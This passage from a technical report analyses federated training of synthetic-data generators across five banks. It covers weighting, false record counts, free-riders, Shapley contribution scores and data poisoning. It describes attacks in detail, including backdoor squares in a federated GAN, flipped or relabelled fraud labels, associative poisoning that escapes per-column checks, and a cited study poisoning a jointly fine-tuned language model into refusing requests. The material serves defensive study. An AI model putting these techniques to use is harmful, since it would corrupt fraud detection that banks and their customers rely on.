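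Cao and colleagues prove that the sums give exactly the pooled result if the similarity weights are the same as they would be for pooled data. There are no local steps, so there is no drift. In a simulation with 6,000 training records, they fitted a linear regression to the generated data and compared the coefficients with the true ones. The average error was 0.158 for FITS, 1.385 for FedTabDiff and 4.667 for HeteroFedSyn. Part of HeteroFedSyn's error presumably comes from its bands and its privacy noise, and FITS adds no privacy noise.

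Cao and colleagues divided the data among ten participants in unequal shares, as with banks A to E: 30, 20, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 1 percent. However, they shuffled the records first, and their theory assumes that all participants draw from one distribution. The participant with 1 percent therefore has a small sample of the same customer population as everyone else, whereas bank E has different customers. The experiment tests unequal sizes but not differing banks, which are likely to cause problems because each participant rescales its columns by its own mean and standard deviation before it judges similarity. When the banks differ, the weights no longer match those for pooled data, and the proof of equality does not apply.

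With FITS, the banks also have to answer questions about every record after training. In a direct run for a million records with eleven columns, five banks would upload about 16 billion numbers.

### Extreme imbalance

All of these tests used data in which the cases of interest were fairly common, but fraud is rarer. In the pooled records of the five banks, about one in ten batches of 512 would contain an example of X. The average batch at bank E contains ten examples, but bank E has only 1 percent of the weight.

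*Privacy-Preserving Financial Fraud Detection*, a case study of South Korean banks, found this to be an obstacle in practice. The first of four problems it lists is that generators for tables degrade when fraud is extremely rare and the data are sparse, meaning that most combinations of values hardly ever occur. The team instead built generators based on graph theory and reports that these consistently beat seven existing ones on two private bank data sets and one public benchmark. The federated part of the project is still under way and concerns detectors. For that part, the team is working with KakaoBank, TossBank and KBank to develop a way to combine gradient-boosted trees. The study is therefore evidence from real bank data that the usual generators perform poorly on rare fraud even without federated training, but it does not show whether the graph-based ones would still perform well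 with it.

### Choosing, and watching for drift

For flat records with a few dozen columns, counts are the sensible place to start. They lose the least from federation, they need few rounds, and all five banks can take part in each round. They also give the banks a simple baseline that a more complex generator has to beat. They do poorly on patterns that involve more columns than any one table has.

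A diffusion model is the better candidate for such patterns, provided that the banks take very few local steps and ensure that batches with rare fraud appear often enough. The evidence for it is one comparison with local models, so the banks should first train a pooled version on public or artificial data to see how much worse averaging makes the model. GANs are the weakest candidate here, since the banks without a pattern train the generator to avoid it. FITS looks attractive for regional branches of one bank, whose customers may well be similar, but risky for banks that differ.

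Whichever network they train, the banks can check for drift during training. Each bank can record its loss on the shared model before local training, after it, and again when the new average arrives. A loss that falls steeply during local training and jumps back every round suggests drift. In the two-bank example with 20 steps, bank 1's loss falls from 14.2 to 0.2 and returns to 14.2 every round. Some of this rise and fall is normal when banks differ, so a clearer test is to switch to one local step per round near the end. If the average loss then drops, drift was keeping the model away from the minimum of that loss. In the example, the average loss would fall from 56.3 to 22.5.

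Averages can hide the loss of rare records, so the banks should also generate a sample every few rounds and count the categories in it that only one bank has. If categories unique to bank E appear in samples from its locally trained copy of the model but not in samples from the newly averaged model, averaging has removed them.

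## Setting each bank's weight

Averaging tends to lose bank E's rare records because E's weight is small. The banks can change the weights, since federated averaging doesn't require weights to match the banks' sizes. But any change also alters which records the finished generator should produce.

### Why the weights define the target

Suppose a generator assigns probability $q(x)$ to record $x$, and training minimises the average of $-\log q(x)$. With weight $w_i$ on bank $i$, the shared loss is

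$$\sum_i w_i\sum_x p_i(x)\,[-\log q(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,[-\log q(x)],\qquad p(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

Only the mixture $p$ remains on the right-hand side. The loss is lowest when $q=p$, so a perfectly trained generator reproduces the mixture, whatever weights the banks choose. This also holds for diffusion models, whose ideal noise predictor depends on the weights in the same way.

The choice of weights affects a fraud detector less than a generator. A detector only has to estimate the chance of fraud given the other columns, and if that chance is the same at every bank, any positive weights lead to the same ideal detector. The ideal generator is the same for all weights only if the banks' data all have the same distribution.

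For the five banks, three common schemes give very different amounts of the mule-account pattern X:

| Weights | Bank A | Bank E | X per million generated records | Effective number of records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to size | 0.60 | 0.010 | 200 | 10.0 million |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 0.40 | 0.052 | 1,030 | 7.5 million |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.200 | 4,000 | 2.0 million |

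The last column is $1/\sum_i (w_i^2/n_i)$, the number of equally weighted records that would estimate an average just as precisely, if values vary about as much at every bank. Equal weights lower this number because a fifth of the target then depends on E's 100,000 records. They also add no information about X. A million records generated under equal weights should contain 4,000 examples of X, twice as many as E has, so the generator can only vary the real ones and may copy some.

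The weights can also change how columns relate to each other. In the earlier example of large night-time transfers, equal weights would lower the fraud rate in the mixture from 15.5 percent to 8 percent, which still matches neither bank's rate.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

Size weights suit synthetic records meant to represent the banks' combined business, for example to test the capacity of a shared payment system or to estimate how many alarms a new rule would raise across all five banks. Equal weights are better for checking that a fraud control works at every kind of bank, or for giving four banks examples of a scheme that only the fifth has encountered. Square-root weights are a compromise. They bring in five times as much of X and lose only a quarter of the effective records, but the output doesn't describe any real population, so it shouldn't be used to estimate fraud rates.

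Reweighting to get more of X also adds ordinary records in the style of bank E, though. Under equal weights, a million generated records contain 4,000 examples of X and 196,000 of these ordinary records, which bank A probably doesn't want.

Oversampling is more precise. Bank E keeps its weight of 0.01 but draws records with X more often during training. If X makes up 40 percent of E's batches instead of 2 percent, it makes up $0.01\times0.40=0.004$ of the target, the same 4,000 per million as under equal weights, while E's ordinary records make up only 0.6 percent of the output. Users who need realistic rates can later discard most of the extra examples if the records carry a label for X. The banks should write down what they oversample, because a bank that secretly repeats chosen records produces the same kind of update.

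Conditional generation lets the user choose the mix. The generator receives an extra input $c$, such as the customer segment or type of fraud, and learns $p(x\mid c)$, so a user can request a thousand examples of X. If $c$ identified the bank, the ideal generator would be the same for any positive weights, and the weights would affect only how well training approaches it. But every participant could then sample E's customers separately, so a segment such as "importer" or "salaried" is safer. Banks may still differ within a segment, and where they do, the weights still define the target distribution.

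Both techniques work only if someone has recognised and labelled the pattern. If bank E hasn't noticed a scheme in its own data, the choice of weights is the only one of these tools available.

### Weighting by similarity

*Fed-TGAN* sets the weights and builds the common encoding from statistics that the banks send before training. For a categorical column, each bank reports how often each category occurs. The coordinator merges the lists of categories, adds up the frequencies across banks to get the pooled distribution, and adds up each bank's own frequencies to get its number of records. For a numerical column, each bank fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of up to ten bell curves that approximates the column, and sends the parameters of the curves. The coordinator draws artificial values from each bank's mixture, as many as the bank has records, and fits a new mixture to all of them. Every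 bank then encodes each number by the bell curve it belongs to and its position within that curve. The mixture has to be representative, because a GAN produced an unrealistic distribution of ages when its mixture was fitted only to the oldest 1 percent of people in a census table.

The weights come from the same material:

1. For bank $i$ and column $j$, the coordinator computes the distance $d_{ij}$ between the bank's column and the pooled one. For categories it uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For numbers it uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
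2. It rescales each column so that all columns count equally, and adds up the results for each bank: $D_i=\sum_j d_{ij}/\sum_k d_{kj}$.
3. It turns this into a similarity, $s_i=1-D_i/\sum_k D_k$, and combines $s_i$ with the bank's share of the records, $n_i/n$, into a score $c_i$.
4. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, $w_i=e^{c_i}/\sum_k e^{c_k}$.

The softmax makes the banks' weights much more equal than their record counts. If the combination in step 3 is a plain sum, every score lies between 0 and 2, so no bank can have more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of another, whereas bank A has sixty times E's records. If the five banks were equally similar to the pool, A would get a weight of 0.29 and E 0.16. If E's customers are instead unusual and account for 40 percent of the total distance, with 15 percent for each of the others, E's weight falls to 0.13,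 and X falls from about 3,200 to 2,600 per million records. The similarity term thus reduces E's influence by about a fifth because its data are rare, even though they are correct.

The test of this term used a case in which a penalty was plainly deserved. Four participants held 10,000 rows each, drawn at random from a public table, and the fifth held 40,000 copies of a single row. The developers compared the full weights with weights based only on the number of rows, and also with a different architecture, in which one central generator trains against a discriminator at each participant. The scores below are the average Jensen–Shannon distance between real and generated categorical columns, so lower is better:

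| Data set | Full weights | Row counts only | One generator, many discriminators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (census records) | 0.149 | 0.261 | 0.370 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| Credit | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Intrusion (network traffic) | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.208 |

The similarity term improved results on all four tables, though only slightly on two of them. The improvement on Adult's numerical columns was even smaller, from 0.027 to 0.026. But reducing the weight of a participant with one row repeated 40,000 times loses no information, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse a generator gets when the same term reduces the weight of a bank like E.

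Differences in size alone had a modest effect in another test, where one participant held 40,000 rows and the other four held 500 each, all drawn from the same table. *Fed-TGAN* beat equal weights on the Intrusion dataset, with a distance of 0.037 against 0.044 for categorical columns, and tied with them on Adult. When all participants sample the same population, equal weights don't change the distribution the model is trained to match, though they make its estimate somewhat less precise.

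The distances compare one column at a time, so two banks with the same marginal distributions count as identical even if their columns are related in opposite ways. The developers left out relations between columns to protect privacy. If X shows only in a combination of four columns, it won't affect the similarity term. E's weight would fall because of its other peculiarities.

### False record counts

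In federated averaging, each bank reports its own number of records, and the coordinator has no direct way to check it. Suppose every bank sends honest updates, but bank E reports 10,000,000 records instead of 100,000. The total becomes 19.9 million, E's weight rises from 1 percent to just over 50 percent, and bank A's falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. A generator that learned the new mixture perfectly would put X in about 10,050 of every million records, and about half of its output would resemble E's records.

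Square-root weights reduce the effect of E's false count but don't eliminate it, since E's weight still rises from 5 percent to 35 percent. With *Fed-TGAN*, the flattened weights limit the damage, but the false count also pulls the pooled statistics towards E, which makes E look more typical and the other banks less so. Equal weights ignore counts, but a banking group can be counted twice by joining as two subsidiaries. If E did this, its weight would rise from a fifth to a third.

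An attacker's weight also matters to defences against poisoning. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures the strength of the attackers by their share of the participants or their share of the records, whichever is larger. For a dishonest E, that is 20 percent with a true count and just over 50 with the false one, which is a majority. (Some aggregation rules avoid this by ignoring or capping the weights.)

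Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, measured how a false data count affects image classifiers. They had 100 participants, of whom ten took part in each round, and let one report three times its true count. On the CIFAR10 photographs, accuracy fell by 2.58 percent with federated averaging, 3.79 with FedProx and 3.2 with SCAFFOLD, so the two remedies for drift did not protect against the false count. These losses are modest, but the participant also exaggerated only modestly. If ten participants have equal amounts of data, tripling one count raises that participant's weight from 10 to 25 percent.

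FedDua, a proposed check, estimates a participant's count of training examples from its update. The total change in the parameters is roughly the number of training steps times the step size times the average gradient, so the coordinator can solve for the number of steps and multiply by the batch size. A small extra network at each participant predicts a correction factor that the estimate needs, and the coordinator compares this factor with values it has learned to expect. With FedDua, accuracy stayed close to the level reached with honest counts.

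This check has a serious gap for banks. It estimates how much training a participant did, but a bank that runs through 100,000 records a hundred times takes as many steps as one that runs through 10 million once. If the banks agree on the same number of steps per round, which is a sensible way to limit drift, the step count is unrelated to dataset size. The gradient and the correction factor also both come from the participant being checked.

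Weights are simpler to set for banks than for phones because auditors and regulators already know each bank's business volume. The federation can fix the weights by contract, using audited figures, before training begins. The contract should treat subsidiaries of one group as a single participant.

Fixed weights still leave a bank free to exaggerate its update. Suppose five banks with equal weights average a single number, and the right value is 10 for bank E and 0 for the rest. The honest average is 2, but if E sends 50 instead of 10, the average becomes 10, which is the value E wants. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses this situation with random noise in each participant's number. A participant gains by magnifying its number when its own mean is large enough and far enough above the group's. When everyone does this, the contributions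 are larger on average than the true values. An unusual bank therefore has a motive to distort its updates even if it doesn't mean to harm the others.

### Participants who contribute nothing

A free-rider wants the finished model without supplying data. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists three ways to fake training: send the shared model back unchanged, send it back with a little noise added, or submit the difference between the last two shared models as an update.

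In parameter averaging, the first of these does little harm. An unchanged model amounts to an update of zero, so the new parameters are

$$\theta_{r+1}=\theta_r+\sum_{i\ne f} w_i\,\Delta_i ,$$

where $f$ is the free-rider. Each round covers less ground, by a share $w_f$, but the target is simply the mixture of the remaining banks. If bank E free-rides with a false count of 10 million records, training moves about half as far per round, and X disappears. Repeating the last difference resembles momentum, a standard trick for speeding up training, so this too usually lets the model converge.

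GANs with one generator and many discriminators are far more fragile. In this design the generator sits on the server, each participant trains only a discriminator on its own data, and the server adds up the feedback from all of them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Free-Riders Attacks in Distributed Generative Adversarial Networks*, a team at Delft University of Technology, put one to five free-riders alongside five honest participants, each with 5,000 photographs from the CIFAR100 collection. Some free-riders used a random discriminator that they never trained. Others trained one on the generator's own output, treating it as real, and a third group used a discriminator that someone had already trained on the same collection. The table shows the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better and a generator without training scores about 400:

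| Free-riders | Untrained | Trained on generated images | Pre-trained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 104.6 | 104.6 | 104.6 |
| 1 | 165.6 | 158.5 | 101.4 |
| 2 | 369.3 | 351.7 | 108.7 |
| 4 | 381.7 | 381.1 | 128.9 |
| 5 | 396.5 | 396.1 | 362.8 |

Two lazy participants out of seven were enough to ruin the generator, although they did not intend to damage it. Even an empty contribution does harm in this architecture, because a random discriminator returns feedback that is as large as anyone else's but unrelated to real images.

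The team's defence sends the same 500 generated images to every participant every ten rounds and compares the scores they return. The server also keeps two discriminators for reference, one untrained and one trained on real images. It drops participants that resemble the untrained one or stand out from the rest. With five untrained free-riders, this reduced the distance from 396.5 to 128.8. With one or two pre-trained free-riders, it made results slightly worse, because the free-riders looked alike while the honest participants varied more, so some honest ones appeared to be outliers.

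In this experiment, all the honest participants held the same mix of images, and the server had 5,000 real images of its own. A federation of banks would have neither advantage. These results add a reason to avoid GANs with many discriminators when some members may contribute little, but nobody has shown that training on payment tables would fail at the same thresholds.

### Measuring what a bank contributes

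The banks might prefer to base weights or payments on how much each one improves the generator. The simplest measure is leave-one-out, the score of the model trained with every bank minus the score of the model trained without bank $i$. It fails when the banks' data overlap. If banks C and D both have examples of the same fraud, removing either one doesn't change the score, so both receive zero.

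The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, fixes this by considering every group that a bank could join:

$$\phi_i=\frac1N\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}},$$

where $N$ is the number of banks and $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained by the group $S$. If the fraud shared by C and D is worth 10 points, each gets 5. The price is a separate model for every possible group. Five banks need 31 trainings, compared with six for leave-one-out, and ten banks need 1,023. A cheaper version saves the updates from one training and recombines them in every round, so that only the scoring multiplies. For five banks this is affordable, though scoring a generator means sampling records and testing them each time.

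Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator, rules out both versions. A bank can still subtract its own update from the total and report its own leave-one-out score, but it has an incentive to inflate that score. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) bases each participant's score only on what the others report. The method's overhead grows linearly with the number of participants. On four image data sets with nine participants, its rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with the true Shapley ranking, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out.

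However, the method rewards free-riders. In an example with three participants whose contributions are worth 0, 1 and 2, it awards scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so the participant who contributes nothing gets a quarter of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this because participants can't directly raise their own scores, though they can still lower a rival's.

All these measures depend on the test data behind $v$, and this is where an unusual bank loses out. The pooled distribution is $p=w_Ep_E+(1-w_E)\,p_{-E}$, where $p_{-E}$ is the mixture of the other four banks, so

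$$p-p_{-E}=w_E\,(p_E-p_{-E}).$$

If banks are weighted by size, removing bank E can change the frequency of any set of records by at most one percentage point, however different E's customers are. A score based on these frequencies will barely change when E is removed. GTG-Shapley, a popular approximation described in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025), would make this worse because it skips rounds and combinations in which the score hardly improves.

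Large banks with rare data can suffer too. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers in which one participant, which they call a Maverick, owns nearly all the examples of some class. They conclude that Mavericks get low Shapley values early in training and roughly average ones later, even when they hold more data than anyone else. The argument relies on approximations of how the loss behaves, and it assumes that the Maverick has at least an average amount of data, whereas bank E has less.

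*Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) computes Shapley values separately for each class and gives more weight to rare classes on which the model does badly. In tests with handwritten digits, this raised the Mavericks' rewards. The banks could similarly score each known fraud pattern separately, if they have real examples of each to test on.

Scores that use only the updates have the same bias more directly. Many reward updates that point in the same direction as the average, which can penalise useful updates for being different, as Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*. They instead measure how evenly an update spreads over the classes in a classifier's last layer. That works for participants with many kinds of images, but a bank that mainly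 contributes one rare type of fraud would again score low. Most generators also have no such layer.

Tying payments to any contribution measure is risky. Shapley estimates are unstable, which makes payments based on them hard to justify, and *FedRandom* (2026) addresses this instability. Pejo and colleagues found that the choice of aggregation rule alone shifts the scores substantially, and that participants can craft updates to raise their own score or lower a chosen rival's. According to *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), Shapley-based rewards can also give participants a reason to split their data for a larger payout, much as equal weights reward a group for joining twice.

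### What the largest bank gains

Bank A has 60 percent of the records. Even if all customers were alike and sampling error fell with the square root of the number of records, joining would reduce A's error by 23 percent and E's by 90 percent. Because customers differ, the shared generator may well imitate A's customers less accurately than one A trains alone.

Some institutions have so much data that they hardly need to share to get more. JPMorganChase trained a single model on up to 400 billion tokens (small units of card, bank-transfer and wire data), according to a paper dated 11 November 2026 and reported by PYMNTS. The model handles fraud detection, payment authorisation and retries of failed payments. Compared with the bank's own specialised models, it improved detection of card fraud by up to 85.5 percent and of fraud in ACH transfers, which run between US bank accounts, by 27.4 percent.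 It makes predictions rather than synthetic records, but the incentive to share is just as weak. *CADENCE* (2026) describes other models on this scale, including Revolut's PRAGMA, with 24 billion events from 26 million users, and a Visa model that learned from six billion card transactions to predict every attribute of a cardholder's next one. PYMNTS also found that 71 percent of financial institutions plan to build new fraud systems themselves, up from 44 percent a year earlier.

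If bank A stays out, the total falls from 10 million records to the 4 million held by the other four banks. E's weight rises to 2.5 percent and X's frequency to 500 per million records, so the generator gets a higher proportion of X but becomes worse at nearly everything else.

Bank A needs examples of fraud schemes it hasn't met yet, such as E's pattern X. A contribution score based on the pooled records would credit A with most of the value and E with almost none, even though E's examples are the ones A wants to pay for. Scoring the generator on fraud patterns missing from A's own data would help A decide whether to join and give E a stronger claim to payment.

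## What a dishonest participant can do

A bank's weight determines how strongly its records shape the generator. Anyone who controls those records, or the update that the bank's software computes from them, has the same influence and may not be acting for the bank. An employee could alter the training table, criminals could break into the training server, or a supplier could deliver mislabeled records. The bank's managers might still believe that they are participating honestly.

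### Who could do harm, and with what access

Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, distinguish outsiders, who mostly intercept messages to learn something about the data or the model, from insiders, who take part in the training and can change its result. Criminals who control a bank's training server are insiders in this sense. They can read the shared model's parameters after every round, the bank's own trained copy and the bank's records. They can't read the other banks' updates, which go only to the coordinator. (A dishonest coordinator could replace the shared model outright, so the banks have to trust whoever runs the server.)

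| Who | What they can change | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a faulty data feed | Records | Nothing, since the damage is an accident |
| Dishonest employee with access to the data | Records | A fraud scheme that detectors miss |
| Intruder on the training server | Records, training program and update | Anything, including a hidden trigger |
| The bank's own management | All of these, and the record count that the bank reports | A generator that suits the bank or is useless to its rivals |

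A vandal or a rival might make the output worse, which the other banks would probably notice. A money launderer gains more from a generator that leaves out one fraud pattern, or labels it "legitimate", because the other banks may train their detectors on the output. Criminals can also benefit from a fake fraud pattern that resembles some harmless kind of payment, since the false alarms use up investigators' time. A backdoor is the hardest attack to find, because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and then it produces what the attacker chose.

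Someone who can change only the records can do limited damage, because the bank's software still trains on them as usual. Altering bank E's records, just like removing them, can change the frequency of any kind of record in the mixture by at most one percentage point. But fraud patterns each make up far less than 1% of the mixture. If an employee at E filled half of its records with an invented scheme, the scheme would appear in 5,000 of every million generated records, 25 times as often as the mule-account pattern X.

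Someone who can write the update faces no such limit. In the earlier example of a single parameter, the five honest updates moved it from 1.00 to 1.11. To move it to 1.50 instead, an attacker at bank E would have to send an update of 41. The bank's honest update is 2.00, so a simple cap on the size of updates would stop the attack. An attacker at bank A would need an update of only 0.75, so any cap that allows E's honest update also allows A's false one.

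The advantage of being able to alter model updates as well as training records depends on the attack. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) compared the two methods in attacks meant to make a language model refuse requests after several participants fine-tuned it together. With 10 percent of the participants malicious, altering records was almost as effective as altering updates, producing refusals in 58.75 percent of cases compared with 66.25 percent. In another comparison with the same share of malicious participants, refusals stayed below 10 percent with either method.

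Bad data can enter training even when every participant is honest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) builds on evidence that poisoned samples can sit unnoticed in ordinary data sets, possibly at every participant at once. Its defence has each organisation cluster its own samples to find suspicious ones, then compares the results across organisations with a second round of clustering. On four data sets for tuning language models, the method found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned samples. It suits banks that want to clean up their own data, but it relies on each bank to run the search, so a dishonest one could keep its forged records.

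### Why a small consortium is exposed

At the same risk per member, intruders are more likely to control a large share of a small federation than of a large one. Suppose that each participant has a 5 percent chance of an undetected break-in, independently of the others. The expected share of compromised members is then 5 percent, whatever the federation's size. Among a thousand phones, about 50 will be compromised, and the chance that intruders control at least a fifth of them is practically zero. Among five banks, a single break-in gives intruders a fifth of the members, and the chance of at least one break-in is 23 percent.

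Two of the five banks make up 40 percent of participants. Three are a majority, so compromising three defeats defences that assume most participants are honest. Bank A alone holds a majority of the weight. Break-ins are not always independent. If three of the banks buy merchant data or training software from the same supplier, one fault at that supplier affects all three.

However, the number of attackers and their combined weight can both mislead about the harm they do. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), some participants training an image classifier mislabeled their pictures of circles. The attackers' share of the relevant records, the circles, explained the harm better than their number did. When half of the participants attacked, they had 50.1 percent of the weight but only 21.4 percent of the circles, so the attack had almost no effect. When three out of ten attacked, with about a third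 of the weight but 64.3 percent of the circles, they succeeded in 12.6 percent of cases after 50 rounds.

By this measure, bank E is a serious risk. It has 1 percent of the weight but every example of X. Anyone who controls its records can delete those examples or label them legitimate, and no other bank has records that would contradict this.

### How one poisoned site damages a shared GAN

Direct tests of poisoned federated generators are rare. In a medical study, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2023) trained GANs across four simulated hospitals. One experiment used 3,297 photographs of skin lesions and another used 5,856 chest X-rays, with the images split randomly and equally among the hospitals. In each of 200 rounds, every hospital kept its discriminator local and sent only its generator to the server,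 which averaged the four generators with equal weights.

One hospital, chosen at random, trained on poisoned images. Every image had the same square in the bottom right corner, randomly coloured on the skin photographs and white on the X-rays. The square was 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the smallest covered 0.4 percent of the image. The hospital otherwise followed the training program exactly.

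The damage spreads in stages:

1. At the poisoned hospital, all real images have the square and generated ones don't, so the discriminator learns to look for the square.
2. It can then tell real from generated images almost perfectly without using the medical content.
3. The local generator gets no useful feedback about how a lesion or a lung should look. Its loss rises, and its parameters move in unhelpful directions.
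4. The server averages this generator with the three healthy ones and sends the result to everyone.
5. The healthy hospitals start the next round from a damaged generator, and whatever they repair, the next average damages again.

The generator could in principle learn to draw the square, but the three unpoisoned discriminators train it not to, just as the discriminators at the four larger banks would train it not to produce X.

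Jin and Li measured the distance between generated and real images with LPIPS, which compares how a trained image network responds to two pictures (lower is better). With the medium square, the distance for benign skin lesions rose 54 percent, from 0.67 without an attack to 1.04, and the distance for malignant ones rose 41 percent. For X-rays of healthy chests, it rose from 0.37 to 0.62. On skin images, the medium square did the most harm, even compared with larger squares, presumably because the square affects the shared generator only indirectly.

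The attack makes the finished generator's output visibly worse for everyone. The team calls it a backdoor attack, but the generator has no hidden trigger.

The poor images also harmed models trained on them. Jin and Li trained classifiers on a few real images plus 1,000 generated ones per class. With one real skin image per class, images from the clean generator raised accuracy from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.73. For chest X-rays, adding images from the poisoned generator to the real ones lowered accuracy. For skin lesions, the poisoned images gave the lowest accuracy when there were more than 200 real images per class.

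A table of payments could suffer the same fault without any attacker. If one bank's system rounds all timestamps to the full minute and the others record seconds, its discriminator can recognise real records by the zeros in the seconds field and ignore everything else. Jin and Li point out that medical images often have such marks naturally. A shared encoding that removes these quirks is therefore not only convenient but also protects against the fault. A diffusion model has no discriminator, so it is less exposed to this fault.

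### FedDetect and its assumptions

Jin and Li's defence, FedDetect, uses the high generator loss at the poisoned hospital as a warning sign. After ten warm-up rounds, every hospital reports its generator's loss along with the parameters, and the server looks for outliers with an isolation forest. This method repeatedly splits the list of losses at random points. A value far from the rest is isolated after few splits, so a low average number of splits marks an outlier.

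If the server finds at least one outlier, and fewer than half of the participants are outliers, it lowers their weights. A participant with $c_i$ flags so far has its weight multiplied by $d^{c_i}$, and the server then rescales all weights to add up to one. The constant $d$ was 0.9 for the skin images and 0.8 for the X-rays. Because the penalties accumulate, $k$ flags multiply the weight by

$$d^{\,1+2+\dots+k}=d^{\,k(k+1)/2}$$

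before rescaling. With $d=0.9$, five flags leave 21 percent of the original weight and ten flags leave 0.3 percent. The rule has no step that restores the weight of a participant whose losses return to normal.

The table gives the average distance over both classes of image and, where there was an attack, over the three sizes of square:

| Training | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.40 |
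| Attack, with FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Attack, then retraining on clean images | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Attack, with flipped or rotated training images | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Attack, with robust aggregation | 1.00 | 0.79 |

FedDetect nearly restored the original quality. The robust aggregation rule, which reverses a parameter's step when too few participants agree on its direction, was about as bad as no defence on the skin images. However, the distance measure is noisy. In one case, retraining brought the distance for malignant lesions down to 0.57, well below the 0.74 of an unattacked generator.

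Three of FedDetect's assumptions are doubtful for banks. First, Jin and Li assume that every participant runs the prescribed program on trusted hardware and reports its true loss. An intruder who can write the update could also report an ordinary loss, and FedDetect would never flag the bank. Second, the poisoners must be a minority. Third, the honest participants' losses must be similar, which was easy to achieve with the four hospitals because they all drew their images from one pool.

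Five real banks will have different losses from the start. Bank E's discriminator can recognise many real records by X, which the shared generator hardly ever produces, so E's generator loss would tend to be high even if E were honest. If the server flagged E ten times, E would lose its influence on the shared generator, and the generator would no longer learn X. Jin and Li didn't test FedDetect on hospitals with different patients, so how often this would happen is unknown.

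### Flipped labels in tables

For tabular data, there is evidence from centralized training. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who owns the real data, works for the firm that generates the synthetic version, or has broken into the systems of either. They altered three public tables, on incomes, law students and bank loans, and trained three kinds of generator on each, including a GAN. They then trained classifiers on the generated records and tested them on real ones.

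The simplest attack flipped a share of the labels. The changes below are percentages relative to clean training, averaged over the generators and tables. The last column is the change in the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data.

| Labels flipped | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | −1.32 | −4.69 | −2.87 | +388 |
| 30% | −2.05 | −9.38 | −4.34 | +284 |
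| 50% | −43.18 | −41.04 | −44.03 | +295 |

Accuracy falls slowly and then collapses, which simple arithmetic can explain. If $p$ is the true chance of a positive label for some record and a share $r$ of all labels flips at random, the chance becomes

$$p'=r+(1-2r)\,p .$$

As long as $r$ is below 0.5, $p'$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is, so a classifier with enough data still picks the more likely class. At $r=0.5$, $p'$ is 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so the classifier can learn nothing from the labels.

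In a federation, a bank with weight $w$ that flips a share $r$ of its labels flips a share $wr$ of the pooled labels. Bank B could flip 20 percent of the pool by flipping all its labels. Only bank A could flip half the pool by itself, and it would have to flip 83 percent of its own labels. If the central results carried over to the federation, one dishonest bank of middling size would lower the others' accuracy by a few percent.

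Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. When 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate. Flipping 10 percent of the labels at random would be easy to notice, because it would raise the share marked as fraud from 1 percent to 10.8 percent. A careful attacker would instead relabel one type of fraud as legitimate, which hardly changes any average.

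Monitoring a generator with one number can be misleading. In the distance column, the mildest attack has the highest value. The same happened when Liu and colleagues kept only the data columns most useful for prediction. Keeping a tenth of the columns raised the distance by 2,927 percent but cut the three classifiers' accuracy by only 2 to 12 percent. Keeping half raised the distance by 430 percent and cut accuracy by 22 to 25 percent.

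Among other manipulations, replacing the real table with random numbers cut the neural network's accuracy by 56 percent, while stopping the generator's training after 10 passes instead of 100 cut it by under 2 percent. Liu and colleagues describe a recipient of synthetic data who has no real records to compare it with. The five banks are better off, because each can test the shared generator against its own customers' records.

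### Changing which columns go together

An attacker can also leave every column looking normal and change only how two of them relate. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, define the attack for two yes-or-no features. Let $P_{11}$ be the share of records that have both features, $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares that have only one of them, and $P_{00}$ the share that has neither. The attacker changes the shares to

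$$P_{11}+\varepsilon,\qquad P_{10}-\varepsilon,\qquad P_{01}-\varepsilon,\qquad P_{00}+\varepsilon .$$

The total with the first feature is $P_{11}+P_{10}$, so the two changes cancel, and the same is true of the second feature. Checking each column separately will therefore not detect the changes, whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

Suppose that at every honest bank 10 percent of payments go to new payees, 1 percent are fraudulent, and 0.6 percent are both. An employee at one bank wants payments to new payees to look less suspicious:

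| Share of payments | Honest bank | Poisoned bank |
|---|---:|---:|
| New payee, fraud | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| New payee, legitimate | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Known payee, fraud | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Known payee, legitimate | 89.6% | 89.1% |

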